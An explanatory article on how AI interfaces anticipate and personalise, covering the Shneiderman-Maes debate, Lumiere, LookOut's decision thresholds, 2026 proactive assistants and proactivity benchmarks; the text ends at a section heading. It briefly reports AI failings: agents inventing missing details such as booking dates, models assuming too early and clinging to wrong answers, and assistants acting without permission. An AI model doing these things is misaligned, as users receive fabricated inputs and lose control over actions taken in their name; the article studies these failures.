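# AI in user interfaces: how systems anticipate and personalise, and what happens when they misjudge intent

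## What an anticipatory, personalised interface is

An anticipatory system, which engineers also call proactive, offers information or takes action before the user asks, based on a guess about what the user wants. For example, a phone might bring up a boarding pass when its owner reaches the airport, or an email program might suggest a reply. Personalisation means changing content, layout or behaviour for one user based on data about that user. Products usually combine the two, but either can exist alone. A flood warning sent to every phone in a valley anticipates a need without being personalised, while a search engine that ranks results by a user's past clicks is personalised but waits for a query.

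A user's *intent* is the goal they are pursuing, whether or not they have stated it, and an anticipatory system has to identify it from evidence. Many such systems keep a *user model*, or profile, which is a record of the user's goals, preferences, habits and relationships. An *adaptive* interface changes itself, for example by moving the most-used commands to the top of a menu, while an *adaptable* interface lets users make such changes themselves. Designers use the term *mixed initiative* when either the user or the system can start an action or ask a question.

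### The loop

These systems run some version of the same loop: they observe, infer a goal, decide what to do, present something or act, and learn from the response. For example, an assistant might have access to someone's email and calendar. On Tuesday, a colleague emails that person to ask if they can go over the budget together on Thursday at three.

The assistant can access the text of the message, who sent it and when, what is on the calendar for Thursday, and perhaps how long the user kept the message open. It has no record that the user and the sender talked in the corridor an hour earlier and agreed to drop the meeting. Adding data sources gives the assistant more of the relevant context, but never quite all of it.

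The system then infers the user's goal. The user most likely wants to add the meeting to the calendar, but may want to decline, suggest Friday, or just read the message and do nothing more. An accurate result of this step is therefore a set of possible goals with different probabilities, even if the software passes on only the most likely one.

The assistant then has to choose whether to stay silent, ask, draft an entry for the user to confirm, or add the entry outright. The choice depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as the probabilities. At 80% confidence, it may be sensible to draft a calendar entry, which the user can dismiss with one click, but foolish to send the colleague an acceptance, because a mistaken one commits the user in front of someone else.

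The result appears as a card under the email or a new block on Thursday afternoon. The system can learn from whether the user confirms the entry, moves it to half past three or deletes it. It is harder to interpret when the user does nothing, because the card may have been useless or the user may never have looked at the screen.

### Shneiderman against Maes

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should behave like this at all. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

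Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects. Every action is quick, incremental and reversible, and the screen responds within a tenth of a second. One of his examples was FilmFinder, which plots about 1,500 films as dots by year and popularity. As users drag sliders for length or pick a category, dots disappear, and the titles appear when fewer than 25 remain.

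Shneiderman's better argument came from a similar display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. Odd lines ran across the picture, and his team suspected a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found a group of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drug possession charge. The lines were the result of drug raids. Nobody had thought to search for raids, and Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern people notice at a glance.

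The demonstrations reflected his view that people can take responsibility for an outcome when they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents obscured this responsibility by making the computer seem to blame when programmers or operators were at fault.

Maes defined a software agent as personalised, proactive, long-lived (it keeps running while the user does other things) and adaptive (it tracks the user's interests as they change). Almost thirty years later, that definition could still describe a commercial product. She wanted such software because computers and their users had changed. Twenty years earlier, every file stayed where its owner had put it. The Web had no single owner and changed constantly, and its new users had too little technical skill to program their video recorders. They also had more and more to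 keep track of, and she reasoned that people delegate when their workload grows too large.

Her working examples included Letizia, which extracted keywords from the Web pages a person visited and searched ahead through the links for matching pages. It could point a scuba diver on an entertainment site to the diving pages further in. The Remembrance Agent showed earlier emails from the sender of the message on screen. Kasbah's agents negotiated the sale of second-hand goods. A seller could ask $12 for a CD, set a minimum of $9 and a time limit of two months, and leave the negotiation to the software.

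Shneiderman objected that a well-designed display would do the job better. Maes replied that she would not fix her own car engine even if the car had a perfect interface for it. Her reply is hard to answer because, even if everything Shneiderman said about good design is true, there is some work people don't want to do.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the way their debate was presented had suggested. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must be able to bypass an agent, and that no agent could predict every film she might want to see. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive algorithms could run out of sight, as they do in a car engine, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes pointed out that part of their remaining disagreement came from studying different users and data. He mostly studied trained professionals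 with well-organised data, while she studied casual users of the disorganised Web.

One exchange has become more important since. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she had chosen applications where errors do little harm, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Suggesting the wrong web page, for example, does no harm. Her argument depended heavily on that restriction, and software that sends email or pays bills falls outside it. Shneiderman's own forecast about natural-language interaction failed. He said it had not been a success and listed the discontinued products as proof.

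Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, soon addressed the dispute and proposed "an elegant coupling of automated services with direct manipulation". His demonstration system, LookOut, handled scheduling and meetings, which is why the email about Thursday is such a common example in this field.

### What language models changed

Each of Maes's agents was limited to a particular setting. Letizia used keywords from web pages, the Remembrance Agent ran inside a text editor called Emacs, and Kasbah needed a marketplace built for the purpose. A large language model, which learns from huge quantities of text to interpret and produce language, removes most of these limits because one model can take in an email, a chat message or a picture of a screen from any application. Older software could pick "Thursday at 3" out of a message by matching a pattern, but it could rarely interpret "same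 time as last week, if your cold is better".

The range of actions these systems can take has also grown. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the step from software that helps draft an email to software that can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply. These abilities don't help the system determine whether the user wants help with the message at all.

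The generality of newer assistants also created a new reason to make them proactive. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler (2026) observes that people who can ask for anything often ask for nothing, or try one idea from a friend and then stop. An unprompted suggestion gives them a place to start. He regards such suggestions as the main difference from earlier assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which mostly waited for a request.

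### The products of late 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) advertises it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Users can connect it to their email, calendar and health information (Albergotti, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*), and it builds a stored profile of them. It checks mail and documents about every 30 minutes, according to *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班*, by the Chinese technology column DoNews. Once a user has given it a goal, it can continue alone, opening a browser and filling in forms. In late October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that roughly a quarter of them used it on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*).

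OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Between conversations, a dot can review the user's connected apps and run scheduled checks, but this work is read-only (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). Since late October, some users have also received unprompted text messages from their dots, a feature introduced as a beta for US Pro subscribers (OpenAI, 2026, *ChatGPT release notes*).

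On 2 December OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot is meant to do. One finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Another finds a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the same update added a view in which users can watch, stop or redirect background work. Ortiz, who had been sceptical about agents, set up a dot, typed nothing further, and began to receive notifications that "honestly amazed" her.

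Anthropic's Duet, announced on 21 October, is for professionals and small-business owners. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), it sends a short brief each morning on the most important items across the user's connected apps, and after that sends a message only when something needs attention. Shao notes that Duet can find an unpaid invoice and draft the reminder without a prompt. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a sample brief in which the assistant has filled in a café owner's health permit form and is waiting for approval to pay the $640 fee. Duet remains by far the smallest launch of the three; at the end of October, people who wanted it still had to join a waitlist, according to Bonifacic's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (2026).

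### Four ways to misjudge a user

In *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, Dotson (2026) warns that Duet might still misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent. Those are different faults, and it helps to distinguish four of them, because a system can commit any one without the others.

It can have the *wrong goal*, as when the assistant prepares a calendar entry for a meeting that the user meant to decline. Something similar happened during the 1997 debate, in which Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While they talked, a colleague borrowed the camera to photograph the stage, and it focused on the poster behind the speakers because the poster filled the narrow area in the middle of the frame. Almost all the photographs were unusable. Shneiderman concluded that agents don't always do what people expect, and that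 using one well takes some knowledge of how it works.

The interface can act at the *wrong moment*. The user may want the entry, but the card pops up over the slides in the middle of a presentation. Microsoft's paperclip, Clippy, became notorious for this sort of intrusion. The interface can also act too late. Duet checks connected accounts only every few hours, because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. If an email arrives at nine proposing a call at ten, the time of the call could easily pass before Duet reads the email. A better guess about the user would not prevent this delay, which comes from the computing that each check requires.

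*Wrong content* is an error in the entry itself, when the goal and timing are both right. The entry might have the wrong Thursday, or three o'clock in the colleague's time zone. Even accurate content can be wrong. Siegler expects people to turn away from suggestions that use personal data in ways that feel "creepy", as a meeting reminder would if it mentioned the user's clinic appointment an hour earlier, particularly on a shared screen.

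A system has the *wrong degree of authority* when it does too much or too little without permission. An assistant that correctly predicts the user will attend, then accepts the invitation without asking, has overstepped. The opposite error is to request approval for every trivial entry until the user stops reading the requests. Approval rules, such as those for dots, try to settle in advance which actions need permission. This matters more now than it did for Maes, whose agents mostly risked showing someone an uninteresting web page.

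The user's response, which the system is supposed to learn from, often doesn't distinguish these cases. Someone may swipe the card away because they are declining the meeting, are busy, are annoyed by a wrong date, or don't want software to touch their calendar. If the system records every dismissal as a wrong goal, it will stop offering calendar entries to someone who wants them but would rather deal with them after lunch.

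## Inferring what the user wants from what the user does

Microsoft researchers started the Lumiere project in 1993 to build software that could infer people's goals, several years before Shneiderman and Maes argued over whether that was a good idea. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that the project grew partly out of earlier models of pilots' goals, which the researchers had used to tailor the information on pilots' displays. Lumiere applied the idea to people using office software.

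*The Lumiere Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a set of Bayesian user models. Such a model gives each possible goal a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the goal explains what the user does. Lumiere's evidence came from the program's state, the user's actions over time, and the words of any question the user typed.

Suppose someone in a spreadsheet selects a column of numbers, then opens and closes three menus without choosing anything. In this invented example, 10% of users who select a column of numbers want a chart, 30% want to change how the numbers look, and 60% want no help. Of those who want a chart, 40% search the menus this way, compared with 20% of those who want formatting and 5% of the rest. Multiplying each group's share of users by its rate of menu searching gives 0.04, 0.06 and 0.03. Dividing each result by their total,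 0.13, gives new probabilities of 31% for the chart, 46% for formatting and 23% for no help. Then the user types "graph" into the help box. If people who want a chart are 25 times as likely as the others to type that word, the probability of the chart rises to 92%.

The menus alone had pointed to formatting. What users say is often much stronger evidence than what they click, which is a problem for software that is supposed to help before anyone asks. Goals also change while people work, so Lumiere's models had to allow for that.

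### What Clippy took from Lumiere

According to the abstract of the 1998 paper, Lumiere prototypes became the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, better known as Clippy. The product used only part of the research. It interpreted typed questions with Bayesian methods, but fairly simple rules decided when the paperclip would pop up with a tip. The assistant considered only a short queue of recent events and kept no lasting profile of the user's competence.

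Those omissions largely explain why people disliked it. Typing "Dear" at the top of a page could bring up an offer of help with a letter, and someone who had written hundreds of letters got the same offer as a beginner. The guess that the user was writing a letter was often correct. The mistake was to assume that the user therefore wanted help, which is a separate inference and usually a harder one.

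*Who's Asking For Help?*, a later paper in the same Bayesian tradition, addressed the second inference. Its model estimated the user's "type", a mixture of personality and mood, alongside the need for help with a text-editing task. An independent-minded expert and a frustrated novice might make the same keystrokes but want opposite things. The paper's evidence came from simulated users, so it provides little evidence of how well software can read a real user's mood.

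### Reading the screen with a language model

Lumiere's designers had to list in advance the possible goals and the events that counted as evidence for them. A language model can work without either list, because it can describe an unfamiliar screen and name a goal in ordinary words. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built a desktop assistant called Coco that takes this approach.

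Coco takes frequent screenshots and matches them with the user's mouse and keyboard actions. Successive screenshots of someone typing are nearly identical, so the software keeps the first and last in each batch and drops any in between whose pixels have barely changed. The rest go to a model small enough to run on a single powerful desktop machine, so the raw images can stay there. The model also receives its own recent notes and some longer-term conclusions about the user from memory.

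It then fills in four fields:

- an observation, which is a short note of what the user has just been doing
- the user's likely immediate goal
- a brief rationale for offering help or staying silent
- a yes or no on whether to offer help

When someone is editing a report with a gap marked "TODO", the observation might be that they have returned to it and started typing, and the goal might be to finish the paragraph. If the decision is to help, a separate agent prepares the help; otherwise, Coco continues monitoring.

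Only the last field triggers anything, but having the model fill in the first three seems to improve its decisions, though not always. Shao and colleagues tested this by having the model return the yes or no alone. They scored it with F1, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of offers that users wanted) and *recall* (the share of wanted help that the system offered), so a low value of either pulls the score down. With a small Qwen model and a prompt that the software revised from feedback, F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.30 when the model skipped the first three fields. Under a different training method the drop was much smaller, and one model did very slightly better without the extra fields.

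Without adaptation, the small models in Coco rarely offered help, and they caught between 8% and 19% of the moments when simulated users wanted it. Adaptation raised the best F1 score to 0.48, but it also raised that model's false-alarm rate from about 5% to 25%. Shao and colleagues call the increase in false alarms slight, which seems to understate it.

Ten people also used Coco for a week. On the first day, six received no suggestion they found helpful. By the end of the week, average F1 had risen from 0.20 to 0.52. A need counted as missed only if the user went on to ask Coco for help, so the scores leave out cases where someone wanted help but carried on without asking.

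During a separate week with one of the researchers, the system had to learn to distinguish situations that could look the same in a screenshot of the document. By the second day, its instructions were to help whenever a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, they were to help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but stay silent when the user was scrolling through the whole document. By the seventh, they also separated writing something new, when this user welcomed help, from inserting material the user had already checked, when this user did not.

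*PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces the yes or no with three options. Its model reads a stream of text, such as a conversation or a lecture, and after each new piece chooses between silence, a fast reply and full assistance. The fast reply, which typically takes under a second, suits a need that the current text makes clear, such as an explanation of a term someone has just used. For full assistance, the system first retrieves material about the user from memory, and the model can still stay silent after reading it. This is sensible because a system that checks constantly can't run a long search every time, and some needs can't be understood without the user's history.

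### Four benchmarks

ProactiveBench was an early attempt to measure how well language models infer what users want from what they do. For *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks on their computers, then used a language model to turn the logs into sentences. At each of the 233 real events in the test set, a model has to propose a task or nothing. A simulator supplied another 6,790 events for training. The best model, a Qwen2-7B trained on this data, had an F1 of 66.47%. A Llama-3.1-8B trained the same way scored 66.25%, and the best models without this training were GPT-4o at 64.60% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62.00%.

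The winning score is less impressive than it sounds, because the trained Qwen model had 100% recall but only 49.78% precision, so about half of its offers were unwanted. Its published figures imply that it stayed silent at only about four of the 233 events. A system that offers help almost every time will miss few needs, which raises its recall and therefore its F1. Lu and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 to 79% by letting it make three suggestions at once and counting a success if any of them was acceptable. That is an easier test, and the user has to read three suggestions.

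*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) was built to capture longer stretches of real work. Volunteers, mostly students, let software take a screenshot every second for more than 500 hours in total. The recordings contain 28,528 events, and in 7,222 of them the person was using a chatbot. The benchmark treats these as the moments when the user wanted help. A model has to predict from the preceding five minutes of activity whether the user needs help now, and what kind.

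For comparison, Tang and colleagues chose moments without a request that resembled the moments with one. With only a prompt, and no extra training or stored user history, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy on timing, at 64.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini tied for the best F1 under those conditions, 71.3%, when told to reason step by step. About half the test moments appear to have been positive, based on the reported scores, so a program that always answered yes would get an F1 of about 67%. Identifying the kind of help was harder. With only a prompt, no model chose the right category more than 38.2% of the time. Adding a record of the user's past habits raised overall accuracy on this task from 31.2% to 39.6%.

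A Llama-3.1-8B model reached 74.0% accuracy on timing when trained on 741 examples of real behaviour, but 62.1% when trained on the same number of synthetic examples. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-Plus both did slightly worse with screenshots than with text extracted from them.

*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise when a person is struggling. It uses recordings of 54 novices who were asked to think aloud while using ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The models get the screen video but not the narration. They have to classify the user's behaviour into one of nine states, such as exploration, debugging or frustration, and pick the user's immediate goal from four options. They also predict whether the user needs help and pick the right kind.

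Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best of eight models at recognising users' behaviour (44.6%), their goals (71.4%) and the kind of help they needed (55.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at detecting whether users needed help at all, with 69.8% accuracy and an F1 of 77.4%. But users needed help in 66% of the test clips, so always answering yes would give 66% accuracy and an F1 of almost 80%, which is higher than Gemini's F1. Claude, by contrast, predicted a need too rarely. It was right 88% of the time when it did, but it missed 91% of the users who needed help.

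The fourth benchmark, *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), requires a system to divide a stream of phone taps into separate goals, describe them, predict the next goal and carry it out. It contains 72,511 intentions across 52 apps, such as ordering a latte without ice through a particular delivery app. Ninety people supplied 13,149 of these by typing a short statement of purpose when they switched apps. Language models generated the rest, but the tests use only the intentions people supplied.

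After training, two small models found every boundary between goals, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model without that training, found 69%. Describing the goals was much harder. The best similarity score between a model's description and the user's was 0.50, where 1 means a perfect match. Mismatches often occurred because the model's description was too general. The best model predicted the right category for the next goal 54.2% of the time.

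The best system completed 22.7% of tasks when it ran the whole sequence, and 47.6% when Yan and colleagues gave it the user's true next goal. Wrong guesses about intent therefore made it fail roughly half the tasks it could otherwise have completed. Even with the correct goal, it failed more than half of all tasks.

All these scores are somewhat dated. The newest models tested in ProactiveBench are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Act2Intention mostly tests models of the same age. GUIDE includes models up to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and ProAgentBench up to DeepSeek-V3.2. Today's strongest models would probably beat many of these scores, so they are better evidence of what makes the task hard than of what AI can now do. In the one direct case of a newer system beating an older one on the same test, Yan and colleagues' best model scored 0.42 for similarity when predicting the next goal, compared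 with 0.22 for the Proactive Agent system, although their model had the advantage of being trained on that benchmark.

Later work suggests that the difficulty persisted in the next generation of models. Xie and colleagues compared their PASK model with models of the Gemini 3 Flash generation and concluded that language models were still weak at this task. Many of the models they tested were good at either helping or staying silent, but not both.

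### Why rare needs lead to unwanted offers

Benchmarks in which users want help in half or two-thirds of the test cases overstate how well a detector would work in practice, because most people don't want help at most moments. Even among the chatbot-using students in ProAgentBench, three-quarters of recorded events involved no chatbot. Each event is a whole stretch of work in one window, during which a system that reads the screen every few seconds would check many times whether the user wants help.

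Suppose a user wants help at 5% of moments, and a detector catches 80% of these but also raises a false alarm at 10% of the other moments. In 1,000 moments, the user wants help at 50, and the detector catches 40 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950. The user therefore wants only 40 of the detector's 135 offers of help, or about 30%.

| Wanted moments caught | False-alarm rate | Wanted offers | Unwanted offers | Share of offers wanted |
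|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 40 | 5 | 89% |

Catching every need barely improves the share of offers that are wanted, whereas cutting false alarms to 2% more than doubles it, to about 68%. Moments without a need outnumber moments with one by 19 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more unwanted offers than wanted ones, even if the system detects most needs. Checking once a minute over an eight-hour day, the original detector would make about 19 useful offers and 46 useless ones.

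The same detector would look excellent on a test where users want help half the time, because 89% of its offers would be wanted. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether people would tolerate the product. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on ProAgentBench imply that it caught 81% of needs but raised a false alarm at about 52% of the other moments. At a 5% rate of need, only about one in 13 of its offers would be wanted, though this estimate is too pessimistic because Tang and colleagues picked unusually confusing moments for their test.

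"False alarm" can also mean different things in different papers. Lu and colleagues use it for the share of offers that were unwanted, which would be 70% for the detector in the first row of the table. The 10% in that row is the share of moments without a need at which the detector made an offer anyway. How many unwanted offers are acceptable depends on how much trouble each one causes the user, which is a matter for the decision to act rather than for the detector.

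### Why the guesses go wrong

The same actions often fit several goals. Yang and colleagues give the example of someone in GUIDE who presses undo repeatedly, who may be confused or may be carefully comparing two versions of a design. Models tended to choose the flattering explanation, often classifying frustrated users as exploring or making steady progress. When the researchers told GPT-4o the user's behavioural state, its F1 score for detecting a need for help rose from 48% to 90%.

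It is easy to read too much into this result, because labels such as "frustration" or "seeking external help" come close to giving away the answer, and they drew on what users had said aloud while working. A product that can see only the screen doesn't have those comments. As with the word "graph" in the spreadsheet, a little speech from the user clarified an intent that the clicks had left ambiguous.

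Systems can also mistake what is in front of a person for what the person is interested in. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ProAgent* with 20 people who wore smart glasses or a chest camera for a total of 92 hours. Some of the comparison systems responded to subway advertisements while the wearer was looking at a phone. Their own system, ProAgent, first tries to verify that the user is focusing on something. When its delivery controls were switched off, it displayed nearly twice as many reminders, and its F1 score barely changed.

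ProAgent made subtler mistakes of the same kind. It compared prices when one participant looked at cheap everyday goods, although that person wanted comparisons only for expensive things like electronics. It also showed bus times when people were just walking past a stop. In both cases the system recognised the scene correctly but misjudged what the person wanted.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a user was browsing with several tabs open and needed no help. A model judged this correctly when it answered directly. When told to reason step by step, it speculated that so many tabs might cause information overload and that the user might want to compare them, and concluded that help was necessary. Each step was plausible, but nothing on the screen showed that the user had any of these problems.

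Intent is also hard to infer because people change their minds, or discover what they want by trying things. Someone may move a picture around a slide five times and put it back where it started. An automated assistant might treat the movement as wasted effort and offer to place the picture, but the user needed to see the alternatives to know which was best. Act2Intention mostly avoids this problem by collecting a statement of intent when people switch apps. This is practical, but it can miss a change of purpose within one app.

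The longer a system watches a user, the easier it is to infer what they want. In GUIDE, models became more accurate as they saw 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of a clip. But help is often most useful near the start, before the user has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach.

Even the "correct" answers in these benchmarks are partly guesses. ProactiveBench had computer science students judge whether a user would accept an offer, then trained a model to imitate their judgments and used that model to score the results. The model agreed well with the students (an F1 of 91.8% on 120 test cases), but the students were not the people who would have received the offers. ProAgentBench has the advantage of using what people really did, but someone who opened a chatbot might still have resented an interruption a minute earlier, and others might have been glad of help without ever opening one.

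In GUIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the labels from the video and narration before people reviewed them. It also scored highest, by a wide margin, at detecting whether users needed help. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be better at the task, but it could also have gained an advantage from being tested on labels it helped write.

Users can miss moments when they would want help, even when they review their own recordings. In the ProAgent study, participants watched their footage afterwards and marked the periods when they would have accepted help. Some didn't mark the need for a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time, but thought ProAgent's reminder was reasonable when they saw it. The benchmark had counted that reminder as a mistake.

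## Choosing to act, to ask or to stay silent

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how to weigh the benefit of wanted help against the trouble that unwanted help causes. His test case was LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program.

### How LookOut handled an email

When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or make an appointment. It used a text classifier, which Horvitz had initially trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that didn't. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in between, and acted without asking if it was high.

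When LookOut decided to act, it worked out a date and time from the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct or save. It could interpret vague phrases such as "later in the week" and "grab lunch". When it couldn't find a definite time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month. Horvitz recommended that systems generally do less when they are uncertain, because a smaller step can still help the user and leaves less to undo if it is wrong.

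In one of LookOut's modes, an animated character asked questions aloud and listened for replies such as "sure" or "go away". If the user ignored it, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, though it waited longer when LookOut judged it more likely that the user wanted help. Users could also choose a manual mode, in which LookOut acted only when they clicked its icon. They could still have a red tick appear on the icon whenever LookOut would otherwise have stepped in.

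### The action threshold

The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The user has the goal | The user doesn't have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts | The user gets wanted help | The user has to deal with an unwanted action |
| The system does nothing | The user does the work alone | Nothing happens |

Horvitz gives each outcome a value, but the decision depends only on the differences within each column. Let *B* be the gain from a wanted action, compared with leaving the user to do the work. Let *C* be the loss from an unwanted action, compared with nothing happening. If the probability of the goal is *p*, acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, acting is therefore better than doing nothing by

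*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is zero when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

This probability is the *action threshold*. Above it, acting is worth more than doing nothing.

Suppose LookOut saves the user 2 minutes when they want an appointment and wastes 1 minute when they don't. It should then act if the probability that they want one is above 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. At 40%, it should act even though it will be wrong more often than right. The average gain is only 12 seconds. If the action is instead to email an acceptance to a colleague, and a mistaken acceptance takes 38 minutes to put right, the same 2-minute gain requires a probability above 38/(38 + 2), or 95%.

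The threshold for acting can change even when the probability that the user wants the action stays the same. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, and less disruptive on a large screen, where an unwanted window covers less of their work. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

### When to ask first

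Suppose being asked a question causes the user a loss of *q*, in time and distraction, and the answer settles whether to act. The system then acts only when the user wants it to, so asking is worth *pB* − *q* on average. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *q*/*B*. It is better than acting without asking when *q* is less than the expected loss from an unwanted action, (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* is below 1 − *q*/*C*.

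If a question takes 15 seconds (0.25 minutes) and the other figures stay at 2 minutes and 1 minute, asking is best when the probability that the user wants the action is between 0.125 and 0.75. The table gives the average gain in minutes compared with doing nothing.

| Probability of the goal | Ask | Act, if a mistake costs 1 minute | Act, if a mistake costs 38 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.05 | −0.7 | −34 |
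| 30% | 0.35 | −0.1 | −26 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | −18 |
| 80% | 1.35 | 1.4 | −6 |

The 80% row shows why a system with that much confidence should draft the calendar entry but ask before sending an acceptance. When a mistake wastes 38 minutes, asking remains the best choice until the probability reaches 99.3%, which is a strong argument for approval prompts before consequential actions. A detector whose offers users want 30% of the time should ask even when a mistake wastes little time.

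Asking is most valuable at the action threshold, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. In the example with the 1-minute mistake, asking at this point saves the user 25 seconds. If the question took more than 40 seconds, either acting or doing nothing would always be better than asking.

Horvitz's own version is more general, since it gives separate values to asking someone who has the goal and asking someone who doesn't. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. Setting a threshold implicitly sets the relative values too. A user who wants LookOut to act only when the goal is more than 90% likely, for example, is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good.

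### Where the method breaks down

The formula requires a value for *C*, which designers rarely know. It varies between people and between mistakes, and a typical value can be badly misleading. Suppose that 99 in 100 unwanted actions waste a minute each, but the hundredth wastes ten hours because it sends a private document to a client. The average loss is about 7 minutes, which puts the threshold at 78%. A designer who watched a few dozen users might see only the one-minute mistakes and set the threshold at 33%. The rare mistake also harms the client, and the user's reaction might not show how much.

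The probabilities can also be wrong. A system is *calibrated* if the things it rates 80% likely turn out to be true about 80% of the time. LookOut's initial training could upset its calibration because half of the training messages called for the calendar. If only a tenth of someone's real mail does, and nothing corrects for the difference, a message with a score of 80% has only about a 31% chance of needing the calendar, and LookOut would act when it should ask. It kept learning from each user's own mail, which should have reduced this problem.

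Overconfidence does the most damage when mistakes are serious. If a system reports 99.5% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, it will send acceptances without asking, and the user will lose an average of 2 minutes each time. Asking would have gained them about a minute and a half.

Questions can also do more harm than the formula allows. The tenth question in an hour is more annoying than the first, and people who are tired of questions answer them carelessly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user wants an acceptance sent, and that users who don't want it click "yes" by mistake one time in ten. Each question then loses the user more than a minute on average, so the system should stay silent. Horvitz recognised the harm in bothering people needlessly, but the simple calculation treats every answer as reliable.

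### Language models answer too soon

Chatbot users have already asked for help, but what they want may still be unclear. The model can act on the most likely interpretation or ask the user which one they meant. *Knowing but Not Showing*, a 2026 paper, reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. The ambiguous questions in its test set have about 4.3 interpretations each. If these were equally likely, a model that guessed would be right less than a quarter of the time.

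*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several other tests with similar results, including ClarifyMT-Bench, in which ten models asked too few questions, a problem that got worse as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, models that operate other software tended to make up missing details when they should have asked for them. Invented details are particularly hard to catch because a made-up date in a booking form, for example, looks just like one the user supplied.

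Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what happens when a user reveals a request gradually. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, so the answer looks like three hours. Then the user mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which changes the answer to five hours.

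Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for writing database queries fell from 97.3% to 43.8%. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording involved in splitting the instruction explains little of the drop.

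The models' best attempts were only about 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on that answer even when new information contradicted it. Two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

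Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks only from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% when the model had the full instruction from the start. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start again with everything in one message.

These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, which had no warning that details were missing, and from conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played the user. Real users may reveal information less methodically, or may notice a bad assumption and object to it. But the test was lenient in some ways, because the simulated user eventually supplied every detail and a correct answer at any point counted as a success.

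### Training a model to ask

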